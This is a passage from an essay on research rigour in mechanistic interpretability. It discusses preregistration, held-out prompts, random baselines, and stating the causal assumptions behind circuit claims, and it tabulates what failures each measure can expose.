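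Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a simulation testing whether an irrelevant number sways a model's estimates, and the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. This work also concerns models' behaviour rather than circuits, but an automated circuit search is similarly easy to repeat and has many settings to vary.

To discourage secret trials, Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot work and whether the results influenced their hypotheses. It also has them confirm that they haven't started collecting data. Vaccaro concedes that people can lie, but thinks a public record makes lying riskier.

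Preregistration works only if the record is public from the start. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) published a hash of its plan, a string of characters that lets readers check whether a copy of the plan matches the original. But the time of registration appears only in the team's private repository, so outsiders can't confirm that the plan came before the results. A public registry would solve that problem, although it couldn't prove that nobody had run the experiment before registering the plan.

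Automatic enforcement can also fail. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports finding no evidence that the script written to enforce its preregistration rules had ever run.

Held-out prompts can help expose a circuit that a team has secretly tuned to its exploration prompts, because the circuit will tend to do worse on new templates. But an ablation that inflates the circuit's score on old prompts will probably inflate it on new ones too. To guard against this, a team could adopt another group's published settings, or register several combinations of settings and report the results for all of them. Vaccaro recommends registering several combinations for researchers who want to claim that a result holds generally.

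### Would rules discourage discovery?

Vaccaro argues that researchers who preregister a study can still report an unexpected finding if they label it exploratory. A later preregistered test would make the finding more credible.

Søgaard and colleagues are more concerned about incentives. If reviewers trust preregistered work more, supervisors may steer students towards safe hypotheses. Researchers who have publicly predicted a result may also try harder to defend it. Allowing a team to relabel its study as exploratory would relieve some of the pressure to defend its prediction. Otherwise, a team whose circuit fails might keep looking for prompts on which it works.

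Their sceptic also argues that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. One working example can show that a method sometimes helps, but showing that it never does would require trying every possible setting. The same applies to circuits, so the plan for the tense search limits any negative claim to one procedure having found no circuit within a stated size. Other teams can add to this modest result.

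Søgaard and colleagues conclude that preregistration should be limited to research in which a false positive would have serious consequences. In circuit research, that would include a study a company gives a regulator as evidence of how its model makes decisions, but not a student's first look at GPT-2 small. This seems a sensible limit for a requirement, though a student might still choose to register a plan, particularly to have something to publish if the search fails.

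### Lighter measures

A team can use held-out prompts and random baselines without registering anything. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which presents a method for finding circuits of attention heads, compares the effect of ablating the chosen heads with the effect of ablating random heads in the same layers. If ablating the chosen heads has a much larger effect, the researchers can rule out that any few heads in those layers would have done as well. Seth and colleagues' null result on training circuits also came from a random baseline.

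Neither test shows that an intervention supports the researchers' causal claim. For example, patching a component might activate a route that the model never normally uses. The output would then change as expected, and the component would appear to matter for the behaviour when it doesn't. Researchers who infer a cause from patching therefore have to assume that the patch didn't activate such a route.

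Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state assumptions like this one. Their proposed rules ask authors to:

1. say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim;
2. name the method that supports it;
3. list the assumptions it needs;
4. test at least one of them, or say what evidence would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were wrong.

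In May 2026, they audited ten interpretability papers, including those on the IOI circuit, ACDC and transcoders:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper state the assumptions behind its causal claims? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it include a test that could show an assumption to be false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it treat a score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without separately stating the assumptions? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

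A paper needed a dedicated section to get a "yes" on the first question. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person graded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. Some of the grades are also debatable. Lin and Liu marked the IOI paper as having no test that could refute an assumption, but they list completeness of the circuit as an assumption of patching, and Wang and colleagues tested it and reported that their circuit was incomplete.

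A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section on assumptions, but its two graders saw only abstracts and basic details like title and venue, so they would have missed a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26). The ten-paper audit is better evidence on this question because it included the main text.

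Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might copy a standard list of assumptions into every paper. Such a list would reveal little by itself, but it would give reviewers something specific to ask about.

### Which failures each measure exposes

| Measure | Hidden failure it can expose | What can still stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | A circuit or label that fits only the prompts used to find it | Settings that flatter the circuit on all prompts |
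| Matched random baseline | A score that other components would have achieved too | A wrong account of what the components do |
| Disclosed assumptions | A causal claim that depends on something nobody tested | A false assumption, until someone tests it |
| Preregistration | A metric, threshold or hypothesis changed to suit the results | Secret trials, and registered projects that nobody writes up |
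| Registered report | A completed study that would have gone unpublished because it failed | Searches abandoned before the team submitted a plan |

Prompt logs would fill a different gap by recording the examples that a team tried and dropped along the way.

A team can still take the first three measures after it has begun its search. It can write new templates, draw random circuits and list its assumptions as late as the week before it submits a paper. By then it is too late to preregister the search, but the team can preregister a test of the circuit it found, as Kadu and colleagues did with their replication.
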